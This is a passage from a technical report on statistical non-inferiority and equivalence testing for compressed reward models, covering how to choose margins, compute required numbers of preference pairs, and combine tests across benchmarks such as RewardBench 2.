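Noise can set a minimum for the margin but can't justify it, because the amount of noise isn't necessarily related to the harm a loss would do. If noise did justify the margin, careless developers could use wider margins. The faulty RewardBench tool changed a reward model's accuracy by five points when the user changed only the batch size, and a 5-point margin based on that noise would have been that wide only because the tool was faulty. Training noise doesn't justify a margin either. If one retraining in five lowers accuracy by 4 points, the developer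 should check every retrained model instead of declaring a 4-point loss acceptable.

### Trading accuracy for cost

Developers compress reward models to save money, and may reasonably accept some loss of performance in return. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trials (SMARTs)* (Ghosh, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2017) defines the margin as the largest loss one would accept in return for benefits such as lower cost. Its example compares a weight-loss programme in which everyone gets a coach with a cheaper one that starts everyone on a mobile app and adds coaching only for people who are not losing weight. The margin is 5.62 lb, half of the 11.24 lb difference found between similar programmes. Lower cost is the reason for accepting a loss, but it isn't used to calculate the margin, which would be the same if coaches charged twice as much.

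*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) includes a cost term in its hypotheses. The test is for researchers who want to replace human annotators with a language model, and it would also suit a reward model that labels preference pairs. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have labelled.

The researcher sets aside one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the language model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining ones. If the others all prefer response A, a model that chose A does better than an annotator who chose B. If both chose A, they tie. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_h the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The hypotheses are

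H₀: ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε

H₁: ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

Ties count towards both shares and cancel out, so the difference is the share of items on which the annotator did strictly better minus the share on which the model did. The cost term ε is therefore a non-inferiority margin, which allows the model to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper.

The researcher runs a paired t-test for each annotator, then corrects for multiple tests so that at most 5% of wins are expected to be false. The model wins against an annotator when the corrected test rejects H₀, and it passes overall if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

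Suppose the annotator does better on 22 of 100 items, the model does better on 18, and they tie on 60. The difference is 4 percentage points. With ε at 0.2, the p-value is about 0.007. With ε at 0.1 it is 0.17, so the same labels no longer support replacing the annotator.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled non-experts, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They set the largest value for experts because replacing an expert saves the most money. They advise a smaller value when annotators often disagree with one another, because otherwise a researcher could hire careless annotators and have the model beat them.

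Calderon and colleagues also varied ε for four language models on ten datasets. Above 0.3 nearly every model passed, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed, so they treat 0.05 to 0.3 as the useful range. This shows where the test distinguishes between those models, but it doesn't show that a shortfall of 0.2 is harmless. They write that any value of ε can be valid if the researcher justifies it, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the considerations.

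Their rule of thumb often allows a wider margin when errors are more serious, because researchers tend to hire experts for such tasks and the rule sets the widest margin for tasks judged by experts. In one of the ten datasets, experts judged the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers, and ε was 0.2.

A better way to choose the margin is to express the savings from compression and the loss of accuracy in the same units. Suppose compression saves $6,000 a month, and each lost point of accuracy costs $2,000 a month in extra human review. The developer breaks even at a loss of 3 points, so the margin must be below 3 points for compression to be worthwhile. This break-even point is not a guide to what loss is acceptable when users, rather than the developer, bear the consequences of the reward model's errors.

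### Margins in standard deviations

Some researchers set the margin as a standardised effect, often 0.2 standard deviations, which counts as small by a convention from psychology. They then don't have to decide how many points matter, but the loss they permit changes with the spread of the data. In the weight-loss example, Ghosh and colleagues divide the margin by the standard deviation of the outcome, averaged over the two programmes. A margin of 5.62 lb is 0.4 standard deviations if that average is 14 lb and 0.2 if it is 28 lb, although it is the same amount of weight in both cases.

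For paired accuracy, the rule produces strange results. The spread of the differences between two reward models depends almost entirely on their discordance rate, D. A loss d equals 0.2 standard deviations when

d = 0.2 × √(D − d²)

| Discordance rate | Loss equal to 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | None: losing every discordant pair is only 0.10 standard deviations |
| 4% | 3.9 points |
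| 12% | 6.8 points |

If the margin is set in standard deviations, a candidate that disagrees with the reference more often is allowed to lose more accuracy. When the discordance rate is below about 3.8%, the candidate stays within the margin even if it is wrong in every disagreement. Rates this low are realistic, since compression changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of verdicts in Shewale and colleagues' experiments. A developer should therefore set the margin in points and use the standard deviation only to calculate how many pairs the test needs.

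### A margin belongs to one set of pairs

Even a margin in points depends on which pairs are in the test. Benchmark builders often remove items that every model gets right, because these take computing time and reveal no differences. The table reuses the 2,000-pair example, in which only the reference was right on 62 pairs and only the candidate on 50. One column leaves out 1,000 pairs on which the two versions agree, and another adds 2,000 such pairs.

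| | 1,000 pairs removed | Original set | 2,000 pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pairs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated change (points) | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| 90% interval (points) | −2.94 to +0.54 | −1.47 to +0.27 | −0.74 to +0.14 |
| Non-inferiority, 2-point margin | Inconclusive | Passes | Passes |
| Non-inferiority, 1-point margin | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Passes |

The candidate and its 112 disagreements with the reference are the same in all three columns. Removing half the pairs doubles the estimated loss, and adding easy pairs halves it. A developer could therefore turn an inconclusive result into a pass by padding the test with pairs that no reward model gets wrong.

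A 2-point margin on the original set allows a net loss of 40 pairs. After 1,000 undisputed pairs are removed, allowing the same loss would require a 4-point margin. A 2-point margin on one benchmark therefore doesn't justify using 2 points on another. The margin is easiest to interpret when the pairs are a representative sample of the comparisons the reward model will make in use, because a 2-point loss then means two more errors per hundred real comparisons.

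### Stricter margins for safety

The FDA advises a smaller M2 when treatment failure can cause irreversible harm such as death, and allows a larger one when the new drug has fewer side effects. Reward models need a similar distinction, because ranking instructions for making a poison above a refusal may do far more damage than ranking a dull answer above a lively one.

A candidate can stay within a single overall margin and still lose a lot in one domain. RewardBench 2 gives equal weight to six domains, so a candidate that lost 12 points on safety (54 of the 450 prompts) and nothing elsewhere would lose only 2 points overall. The developer should test safety separately, with its own margin, and require the candidate to pass both the safety test and the overall test.

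If one wrong ranking on safety does as much harm as ten ordinary ones, a 2-point margin elsewhere implies a 0.2-point margin for safety. The 450 safety prompts are too few to show that the loss is below that margin. Even if 4% were discordant and split evenly, 9 to 9, the data would still be compatible with a loss of about 1.5 points. The legitimate options are to collect more safety prompts or to report that the test was inconclusive. Widening the margin to fit the data would not be justified, because the margin was based on the harm a wrong ranking does.

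The two kinds of safety error may also need different margins. A reward model that starts to prefer needless refusals makes a system annoying, but one that starts to prefer dangerous answers can cause irreversible harm.

### Is every margin arbitrary?

The methods give different results. The candidate in the 2,000-pair example may have lost up to 1.47 points. It passes if the margin is set by requiring it to keep 90% of the reference's lead over guessing (2.8 points) or at 0.2 standard deviations (4.6 points), but it does not pass with the 0.5-point margin from the best-of-16 results. A developer could therefore choose whichever method gives the result they want.

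EFSPI, a federation of European statisticians in the drug industry, has made a similar complaint about M2. It objected to the FDA's 2010 draft on the grounds that the choice of a fraction is "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood", and proposed using M1 alone. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, a trade-press report, notes that the FDA's final version did not redefine M2.

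EFSPI's proposal would remove the need to judge how large a loss is acceptable, but any reward model that did better than guessing would then be accepted. A detection test doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can pass with any loss that the sample is too small to reveal. Nobody chose that limit by considering the consequences, whereas a declared margin is at least a choice that critics can dispute.

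Koobs and Koning go further, arguing that a margin can rarely be justified objectively and that researchers should report the upper bound on the effect instead of testing against a margin. For a non-inferiority claim, this bound is the smallest margin at which the test would pass, which is 1.47 points in the example. Readers can compare it with the loss they are willing to tolerate, whether that is 1 point or 2. In their view, researchers should test against a fixed margin only when a decision depends on whether the effect crosses that exact number.

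Campbell and Gustafson objected that a test at this margin always rejects the null hypothesis, by construction. Ng pointed out that a second study of the same size would confirm the result only about half the time. In the example, if the true loss is 0.6 points, a repeat study has about a 50% chance of ruling out a loss of 1.47 points and an 84% chance of ruling out a loss of 2. Koobs and Koning reply that, despite both objections, the bound is still guaranteed to exceed the true loss at least 95% of the time.

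They are right about the bound, but the objections apply if a developer presents it as a passed test. The best practice is to declare a margin in advance, justify it by its consequences, and report the smallest passing margin beside it. The developer also has to fix the confidence level beforehand, because calculating bounds at 90%, 95% and 99% and then choosing the most convenient one breaks the error guarantee. Koobs and Koning propose using e-values, which are measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when the null hypothesis is true. These produce a bound for every confidence level, and the reader can choose a level after seeing them all. The error guarantee then holds on average over such choices.

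Some recent AI papers already report more than one margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated answers from ten language models against expert answers. Eight of the models scored between 77.6% and 80.5%, where 100% is the greatest possible departure from the expert answer. All 28 pairs of these models passed as equivalent with the declared margin of 5 points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3. The finding of equivalence therefore depends on the 5-point margin only for the models furthest apart.

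*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest margin for every comparison. It tests whether cheaper language models can match more expensive reasoning models at turning 635 written customer-service rules into working software instructions. Both cheaper models worked from a shortlist of the relevant actions and conditions. A program assembled GPT-5.3-chat's final output, while GPT-4.1 wrote its own. The reasoning models did everything from one long prompt. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also judged whether each result was valid, and any bias towards its own output would make it harder for the cheaper models to match it. The declared margin was 5 points in either direction.

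| Cheaper model | Reasoning model | Estimated difference (points) | 90% interval (points) | Smallest equivalence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.2 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | −8.4 | −11.8 to −4.9 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −12.6 | −15.9 to −9.3 | More than 15 |

Only the comparison between GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.2 passed at the 5-point margin. Iyer and colleagues describe the result against Claude Opus 4.6 as near-parity rather than a match. They call their margin strict, although 5 points is a net difference of about 32 rules out of 635. A company that reviews every result by hand, as they say happens before deployment, might accept that many extra errors, but a company without that review might not. A company that would welcome an improvement needs only a non-inferiority test.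 Iyer and colleagues did not run one, but their published intervals show that GPT-5.3-chat would have passed against GPT-5.2 with a margin only slightly above 2 points.

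## How many preference pairs does a certificate need?

A certificate is a passed non-inferiority or equivalence test at a margin declared in advance. The number of preference pairs a certificate requires depends mainly on the margin and on how often the two reward models disagree. Calculating this number beforehand helps a developer avoid running a test that even a sound candidate would probably fail.

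### From a margin to a sample size

Let D be the discordance rate, n the number of pairs and m the margin. If the candidate has no true loss, the standard error (SE) of the estimated change in accuracy is √(D/n). A non-inferiority claim passes at the 5% level when the estimate is above −m + 1.645 × SE. The estimate varies around zero from sample to sample, and in 80% of samples it is above −0.842 × SE. The test therefore has 80% power when these two thresholds coincide:

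−m + 1.645 × SE = −0.842 × SE

This gives m = 2.487 × SE. Replacing SE with √(D/n) and solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / m² ≈ 6.18 × D / m²

With 5% of pairs discordant and a margin of 2 percentage points, the developer needs 773 pairs for 80% power. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 1 point raises it to about 3,090. Raising the power to 90% has a smaller effect. The normal quantile for power rises from 0.842 to 1.282, and the 2-point margin then requires 1,071 pairs.

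The invented 400-pair study described earlier was too small by this standard. Its discordance rate was 5.5%, so a candidate with no loss would have passed at a 2-point margin only about 52% of the time.

The formula doesn't include accuracy. Comparing two reward models that are both right 60% of the time takes the same number of pairs as comparing two that are both right 90% of the time, if the rate of disagreement is the same.

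The same calculation works for preference confidence if the variance of the drops, s², replaces D. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and a margin of 0.02, 155 pairs are enough if the true mean drop is zero.

### When the candidate is slightly worse

Compression usually costs a little accuracy, and a small true loss makes the claim much harder to support. If the true loss is δ, the test has to distinguish δ from m, so the gap between them replaces the margin. Hong and colleagues give a general version of this formula, which for paired accuracy is approximately

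n ≈ 6.18 × D / (m − δ)²

The table shows the number of pairs for 80% power at a discordance rate of 5%.

| True loss | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,092 | 773 | 344 |
| 0.5 points | 12,366 | 1,374 | 495 |
| 1 point | Not possible | 3,092 | 773 |
| 1.5 points | Not possible | 12,366 | 1,374 |

A developer who assumes no loss and collects 773 pairs has only a 34% chance of passing at a 2-point margin if the true loss is 1 point. Planning for the loss seen in earlier compressions of similar models is safer. If that loss is close to the margin, trying a gentler compression may be better than paying for more labels.

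### Finding the discordance rate

The developer also needs a value for D before the test. With a 2-point margin and no true loss, the test needs about 170 pairs if D is 1.1%, the lowest rate Shewale and colleagues found, and about 1,910 if D is 12.3%, the highest. Larger models generally had lower rates. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had rates of 1.1–1.6%, and the one with 0.6 billion had rates of 6.8–12.3%.

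A small pilot gives a usable estimate of the rate. Shewale and colleagues used the rate on 200 RewardBench pairs to predict the rate on the remaining pairs, and were off by about 1 percentage point on average. If the developer plans for 5% and the true rate is 6%, the test needs 20% more pairs than planned.

High discordance often comes with a real loss, which a larger sample can't fix. The 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 5.0 points in one 4-bit format, so more pairs would only make it more certain to fail at a 2-point margin.

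Shewale and colleagues publish the discordant counts for six reward models, each in four 4-bit formats. In a non-inferiority test on those counts, which cover all 2,985 RewardBench pairs, 13 of the 24 versions pass at a 2-point margin and 8 pass at a 1-point margin. The 13 include all four versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, even though McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 for each. RewardBench is therefore large enough to certify many compressed reward models at a 2-point margin, at least for its own mix of prompts.

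### What 1,707 comparisons of compressed models show

The largest collection of discordance rates comes from language models rather than reward models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) assembled an "atlas" of 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some comparisons come from a public leaderboard's archive of models from 2023 that volunteers compressed. The others come from compressed versions of Llama 3.1 released by Neural Magic and Red Hat. Singh matched the answers item by item and kept only items where both models received exactly the same prompt.

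The median discordance rate was 12.0%, and the median absolute change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The discordance rate was about five times larger because most gains and losses cancelled out. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model and the original each got 34 right that the other got wrong.

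The ratio of five depends on the number of items, so it is not a fixed property of compression. Chance differences in accuracy shrink as a test grows, while the discordance rate stays about the same. With 246 items and 12% discordance, chance alone would produce a median change of about 1.5 points, and the ratio would be about eight.

Singh also tested each comparison for equivalence within 2 points and for a significant difference. Eleven comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different, so they appear in two rows of the table.

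| | 2023 models | Llama 3.1 models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 | 1,707 |
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 68 | 53 | 121 |
| Significant difference | 371 | 19 | 390 |
| Neither | 967 | 240 | 1,207 |

The data were inconclusive in 71% of the comparisons, neither certifying the compressed model nor showing a difference. Newer compression methods change fewer answers, but they had little effect on this share, which was 78% for the Llama 3.1 models and 69% for the older models.

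Much of this comes from how the atlas divides the data. Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,311 each cover a single subject from MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. An average subject has 246 questions, and with so few, a model can pass at 2 points only if the discordance rate is below 3.6%. The 71% is therefore good evidence that small subsets rarely give a conclusive result, but it is of little use for judging a full run of MMLU, which is large enough for most 2-point claims.

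Singh uses the atlas to estimate how many items each benchmark needs. Non-inferiority at 2 points typically requires 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Singh concludes that the requirement depends on discordance rather than difficulty. The formula supports this, but the gap between the two benchmarks is weak evidence for it because the gap may be due to the models. Every MMLU comparison in the atlas involves the 2023 models, and every GPQA comparison involves Llama 3.1. A developer should measure discordance on their own reward models instead of using a benchmark's figure.

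### An audit of 16 claims

Singh then checked how developers support claims that compression does no harm. The audit began with 17 claims from research papers on compression methods, official pages for compressed models, and software vendors' documentation. Singh dropped one because the sentence recorded as the claim did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a measured result, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept. None released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, although three did so for other tasks. Nobody else can run the paired test without those results.

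Ten of the 11 claims that Singh could assess were tested on enough items for a 2-point margin. Singh used discordance rates from the atlas because no source reported its own. The exception was the claim in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method. Its test had 1,838 items and needed an estimated 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if the discordance rate were slightly lower.

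An earlier version of the audit counted four claims as tested on too few items, using the largest accuracy change each source reported as that source's margin. Singh withdrew this analysis because a measured change isn't a declared tolerance. The audit therefore supports the complaint that developers don't declare margins or release their data, but not the complaint that they test on too few items.

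Singh also tested a source of variation that a larger test set can't remove, which is the sample of text that GPTQ and another method, AWQ, use to decide how to compress a model. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five samples from the same source, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. The MMLU accuracy of one model compressed with GPTQ varied by 6.4 points across samples. A certificate therefore applies only to the compressed model that the developer tested, and a developer who compresses the reference again needs a new certificate.

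### A correction for equivalence tests

Singh's sample sizes are correct for non-inferiority but too small for equivalence, the claim they are meant to support. Singh calculates them using the standard normal quantiles 1.645 and 0.842, and describes the result as the number of items that gives TOST 80% power when the true difference is zero.

TOST passes only if both of its one-sided tests reject. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* bases its exact power function for comparing two group means on this rule. With Singh's number of items, 20% of samples fail the test for a loss and another 20% fail the test for a gain. No sample fails both, so the power is 60%.

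To reach 80%, the developer has to limit each kind of failure to 10%, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × D / m² ≈ 8.56 × D / m²

This raises every figure by about 39%. At the atlas's median discordance rate and a 2-point margin, equivalence needs about 2,570 items instead of 1,855. MMLU's typical requirement rises from 2,164 to about 3,000, and GPQA's from 749 to about 1,040.

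The correction also means that certifying equivalence takes more items than detecting a difference as large as the margin, contrary to Singh's remark. A two-sided detection test with 80% power has a multiplier of 7.85, which is above the uncorrected equivalence multiplier of 6.18 but below the corrected one of 8.56.

With the corrected formula, the ten adequate tests in the audit remain adequate, and the GPTQ result becomes clearer. The GPTQ paper would need about 2,780 items to support equivalence. Even if its discordance rate were at the lower quartile of the matching comparisons in the atlas, it would need about 1,890, slightly more than it had. If the paper claims only that compression does no material harm, a non-inferiority test is enough, and Singh's original figure of 2,010 still applies.

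### What RewardBench 2 can certify

A developer with a fixed benchmark can turn the formula around to find the smallest margin that gives a sound candidate an 80% chance of passing:

m = 2.487 × √(D/n)

The table applies this to the six domains of RewardBench 2, assuming no true loss. A discordant item here is a prompt on which exactly one of the two reward models picks the right answer out of four. The 5% and 10% discordance rates are assumptions. Shewale and colleagues found rates of 12–13% on some adversarial parts of the original RewardBench, so 10% is plausible for the harder domains.

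| Domain | Prompts | Smallest margin at 5% discordance (points) | At 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Several right answers | 102 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Unweighted average of the six | 1,865 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

These figures are rough, especially for the smaller domains. At 5% discordance, the mathematics domain would have only about nine discordant prompts, so the developer should use Tango's interval for the test itself. The formula covers only right-or-wrong results, so it doesn't fully apply to the last domain, which Malik and colleagues score partly on the gaps between scores.

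A difference of several points on the leaderboard can come from very few prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 70.5% in mathematics and its version 0.2 scores 67.2%, a difference of six prompts. Even if those six were the only prompts that one version got right and the other got wrong, the data would be compatible with a true loss of about 5.4 points.

Weighting the domains equally makes the benchmark's overall score less precise than its 1,865 prompts suggest. For an unweighted average of six domains with the same discordance rate, the standard error is

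SE = (1/6) × √(D/n₁ + D/n₂ + … + D/n₆)

where n₁ to n₆ are the numbers of prompts in each domain. At 5% discordance this is 0.62 points. If every prompt counted equally, it would be 0.52 points. The average is therefore only as precise as a simple test with about 1,290 prompts. The domain with 102 prompts has 5% of the benchmark's prompts but contributes 35% of the variance.

The benefit of adding prompts therefore depends heavily on the domain. Adding 100 prompts to the smallest domain would lower the certifiable margin for the average from 1.55 points to 1.41, while adding them to the largest would lower it only to 1.54.

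All of these margins are much larger than the 0.2-point safety margin suggested earlier. At 4% discordance and no true loss, showing non-inferiority within that margin takes about 61,800 safety prompts, more than 130 times as many as RewardBench 2 has.

### Several pairs from one prompt

A certificate also needs more pairs when the pairs are related. Suppose a developer splits each RewardBench 2 safety prompt into three pairs, matching the right answer with each wrong one. The 450 prompts then give 1,350 pairs, but these are not independent, because the three pairs from each prompt share the same right answer.

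A standard correction multiplies the required number of pairs by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of pairs per prompt. Each pair counts as −1 if only the reference is right, +1 if only the candidate is right, and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the correlation between these values for pairs that share a prompt. At 5% discordance, 1,350 independent pairs could certify a margin of 1.5 points. If ρ is 0.5, the true figure is 2.1 points. If ρ is 1, it is 2.6 points, the same as with one pair per prompt.

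Extra pairs per prompt can still be worthwhile if prompts are scarce. Testing a 2-point margin at 5% discordance takes 773 prompts with one pair each. With ten pairs per prompt and a ρ of 0.2, it takes about 2,160 pairs but only 217 prompts.

Hong and colleagues avoid specifying ρ by estimating the variance from each group's total in a pilot dataset and using it in the sample-size formula. In a simulation with groups of 100 items, the formula gave a sample size of 72 groups for 80% power in a non-inferiority test, and the test passed in 80.2% of 1,000 simulated datasets. They estimated the variance from an unusually large pilot of 2,000 groups, so a developer with a small pilot should expect a less accurate sample size.

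The groups should be the largest units that are independent of one another. If a benchmark contains several rewordings of one question, or many prompts from one user, the unit is the question or the user, not the prompt.

### A bound that needs no labels

For pairwise choices, a developer can sometimes support the claim without any labels. Suppose two reward models each choose between the same two responses. If they choose the same one, they are either both right or both wrong, whichever response the label favours. Their accuracies can therefore differ only because of the pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share d of pairs, then

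|candidate's accuracy − reference's accuracy| ≤ d

The difference equals d only if one model is right in every disagreement. For example, suppose a developer runs both models on 10,000 unlabelled pairs from different prompts and finds 90 disagreements. The observed share is 0.90%, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is

0.90% + 1.645 × √(0.009 × 0.991 / 10,000) ≈ 1.06%

The candidate has therefore lost no more than about 1.06 points, so it passes at a 2-point margin. The bound also rules out a gain larger than that, so it supports equivalence as well as non-inferiority. It holds for any set of labels, so disputes about which response is better don't affect it.

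The label-free bound is pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that the candidate is wrong in every disagreement. In Shewale and colleagues' data, it would pass only 5 of the 24 compressed versions at a 2-point margin, one of them by about 0.01 points, while the test that uses labels would pass 13. For the Llama-3.2-1B reward model in NF4 format, the label-free bound on the loss is 4.6 points. Using the labels lowers the bound to 0.6 points because the 119 disagreements split almost evenly.

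### Labelling only the disagreements

The developer needs only those 119 labels to get the tighter bound, since the other 2,866 pairs cancel out. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) builds this idea into a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. The system measures disagreement between the old and new versions on unlabelled data, and people then label only the items on which the two versions disagree.

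Renggli and colleagues wanted to estimate the difference in accuracy to within 1 point with 99.99% reliability, a stricter standard than 80% power and a 5% error rate. They used an inequality that holds for any sample size instead of a normal approximation. If the two versions disagree on no more than 10% of items, their method needs about 21,900 items, and people have to label 2,188 of them. A more basic method would need more than 46,000 labels to estimate even one model's accuracy to that standard.

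With the less demanding formula used so far, a 2-point margin at 5% discordance requires 773 pairs but only about 39 labels. The 0.2-point safety margin requires 61,800 pairs and about 2,470 labels, which is feasible for a developer who has plenty of unlabelled safety prompts with two responses each. The labellers should not know which model chose which response, because a preference for either model would directly bias the result.

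This method measures the difference in accuracy between the two models but not the accuracy of either one, so a developer who sets the margin as a fraction of the reference model's accuracy above chance still needs labels for a random sample of all the pairs.

Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to save effort: removing items on which the models are unlikely to differ. They ran an uncompressed language model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 questions on which a version with an 8-bit cache differed from the original.

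This works well for detecting a loss, but the 202 missing disagreements are a problem for a certificate because they could hide a loss of up to 1.7 points on the full benchmark. Reward models score text quickly, so it is usually safer to score every pair with both versions and reduce only the labeling.

### Where the label-free bound fails

The reference and candidate models have to judge the same pairs. If they judge different sets, the developer can't count their disagreements or infer the number from similar overall accuracies.

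Ties can also hide disagreements. Suppose the reference scores response B above response A, and the candidate scores them equally. A program that checks only whether A scored higher records an agreement, because A didn't score higher under either model. But if B is labelled as the better response and a tie counts as an error, only the reference is right. Ties are common when a model stores its scores with few digits. In one of Shewale and colleagues' experiments, two or more of 64 answers shared the top score on 12–15% of problems. The bound still holds if the developer counts a pair as a disagreement whenever exactly one of the models gives a tie.

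With more than two responses, the bound is still valid but often too wide to be useful, because two models can choose different responses that are equally good. Shewale and colleagues had the original and NF4 versions of the Llama-3.2-1B reward model each choose the best of 64 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two versions chose different responses on 50.3% of the problems, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%. Since responses with the same final answer get the same grade, the share of correct answers in that sample could have differed by at most 4.5 points, and it actually differed by 0.8.

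Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of data in the sample. Shewale and colleagues used the disagreement rate on RewardBench to predict the rate on mathematics problems with deliberately persuasive wrong answers. The prediction was off by 3.4 percentage points on average, more than three times the error for other RewardBench pairs. A bound of 1.06 points from ordinary chat prompts therefore can't certify a reward model for mathematics, or for the answers that a policy writes late in RLHF. The developer can easily repeat the count on fresh responses, because both models only need to score them.

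## What happens when a claim covers many conditions or many successive versions?

Developers usually want to claim that a reward model is not degraded on several kinds of data, for instance that compression did no material harm in chat, mathematics, code or safety. They also release successive versions and want to claim that the latest is as good as the first. Both claims require several tests, and the risk of a wrong conclusion depends on how the developer combines them.

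### Every condition has to pass

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a candidate is not materially worse in any of ten conditions. The developer runs a non-inferiority test in each condition at the 5% level and makes the claim only if all ten pass. This procedure needs no correction for the number of tests. If the claim is false, the candidate is worse by at least the margin in at least one condition, and the test for that condition passes at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other nine tests to pass as well cannot raise the chance of making a false claim.

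Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Berger and Hsu applied the principle to drug equivalence in 1996. TOST is an example, with one test for loss and one for gain. The 5% is the worst case, when the candidate has lost exactly the margin in one condition and is well within it in the others. If it had lost exactly the margin in ten independent conditions, all ten tests would pass about once in ten trillion attempts.

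Sound candidates pay for this strictness. The table assumes independent conditions and no true loss in any of them.

| Conditions | Chance that all pass with 80% power each | Power each test needs for 80% overall | Data per condition, relative to a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 51% | 92.8% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 26% | 96.3% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 2.2 |

With a 2-point margin and 5% discordance, ten conditions therefore need about 16,700 pairs in total, compared with 7,730 if the developer plans each test separately. In RewardBench 2, the number of prompts in each of the six domains is fixed, so the margins have to be wider instead. A sound candidate has an 80% chance of passing all six only if the margins range from 3.5 points in the largest domain to 7.6 in the smallest. If the developer planned each domain's test separately, margins of 2.5 to 5.5 points would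 be enough.

Conditions are often related, as when a developer makes ten altered versions of the same pairs. The tests then tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that all ten pass is usually higher than 11%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a planning rule that holds whatever the correlation. The rule comes from Spotify, where a product change has to pass a non-inferiority test on every "guardrail" metric. In one example, an experiment aims to increase time spent on music, and a guardrail checks that time spent on podcasts has not fallen by more than the margin.

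Schultzberg and colleagues correct the power of the guardrail tests but not their significance level. They use Bonferroni's method, which divides an error rate by the number of tests. For 80% power across ten conditions, each test may fail a sound candidate 2% of the time (20% divided by ten), so each needs 98% power. This requires only about 2% more data than a calculation that assumes the conditions are independent.

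### What an average can hide

Testing the average over all conditions needs less data, but it can hide a serious loss in one of them, as with the safety domain of RewardBench 2. ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Zang and colleagues audited, had standardised effects between −0.216 and 0.061 for eight of the ten alterations to chat pairs. The effect was 0.350 for replacing words with synonyms and 0.500 for translating the responses. The average of all ten is 0.016, with an upper bound of about 0.16. A developer who set a limit of 0.2 on the average would pass ArmoRM even though translation badly disturbs it.

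The same can happen across subject areas. Zang and colleagues describe a reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, as exceptionally robust on code but significantly vulnerable on safety. Someone who saw only a score averaged over both would not know to avoid using it on safety data.

Kübler and colleagues dealt with this problem by combining benchmarks in three ways. Their pooled test treats all items as one dataset, which works best when a loss is spread across the benchmarks. Their max-drop test picks the benchmark with the strongest evidence of loss, then simulates how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong on at least one benchmark. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values and falls between the other two tests. In their simulations, the max-drop test had the most power when the loss was confined to one benchmark. For the compressed 8B model with an overall loss of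 0.11 points, the p-value was 0.21 with the pooled test and 0.014 with the max-drop test.

All three tests are designed to detect degradation. A developer who wants to certify that a model is non-inferior should instead run a separate non-inferiority test on each benchmark, and can make the overall claim only if the model passes every one.

### Corrections for running many tests

Researchers who run many detection tests usually correct for chance false alarms. They often use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and Reward Auditor uses a group-aware version of it. In the standard procedure, the researcher sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/K. The tests with the k smallest p-values count as significant. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of these findings are false on average.

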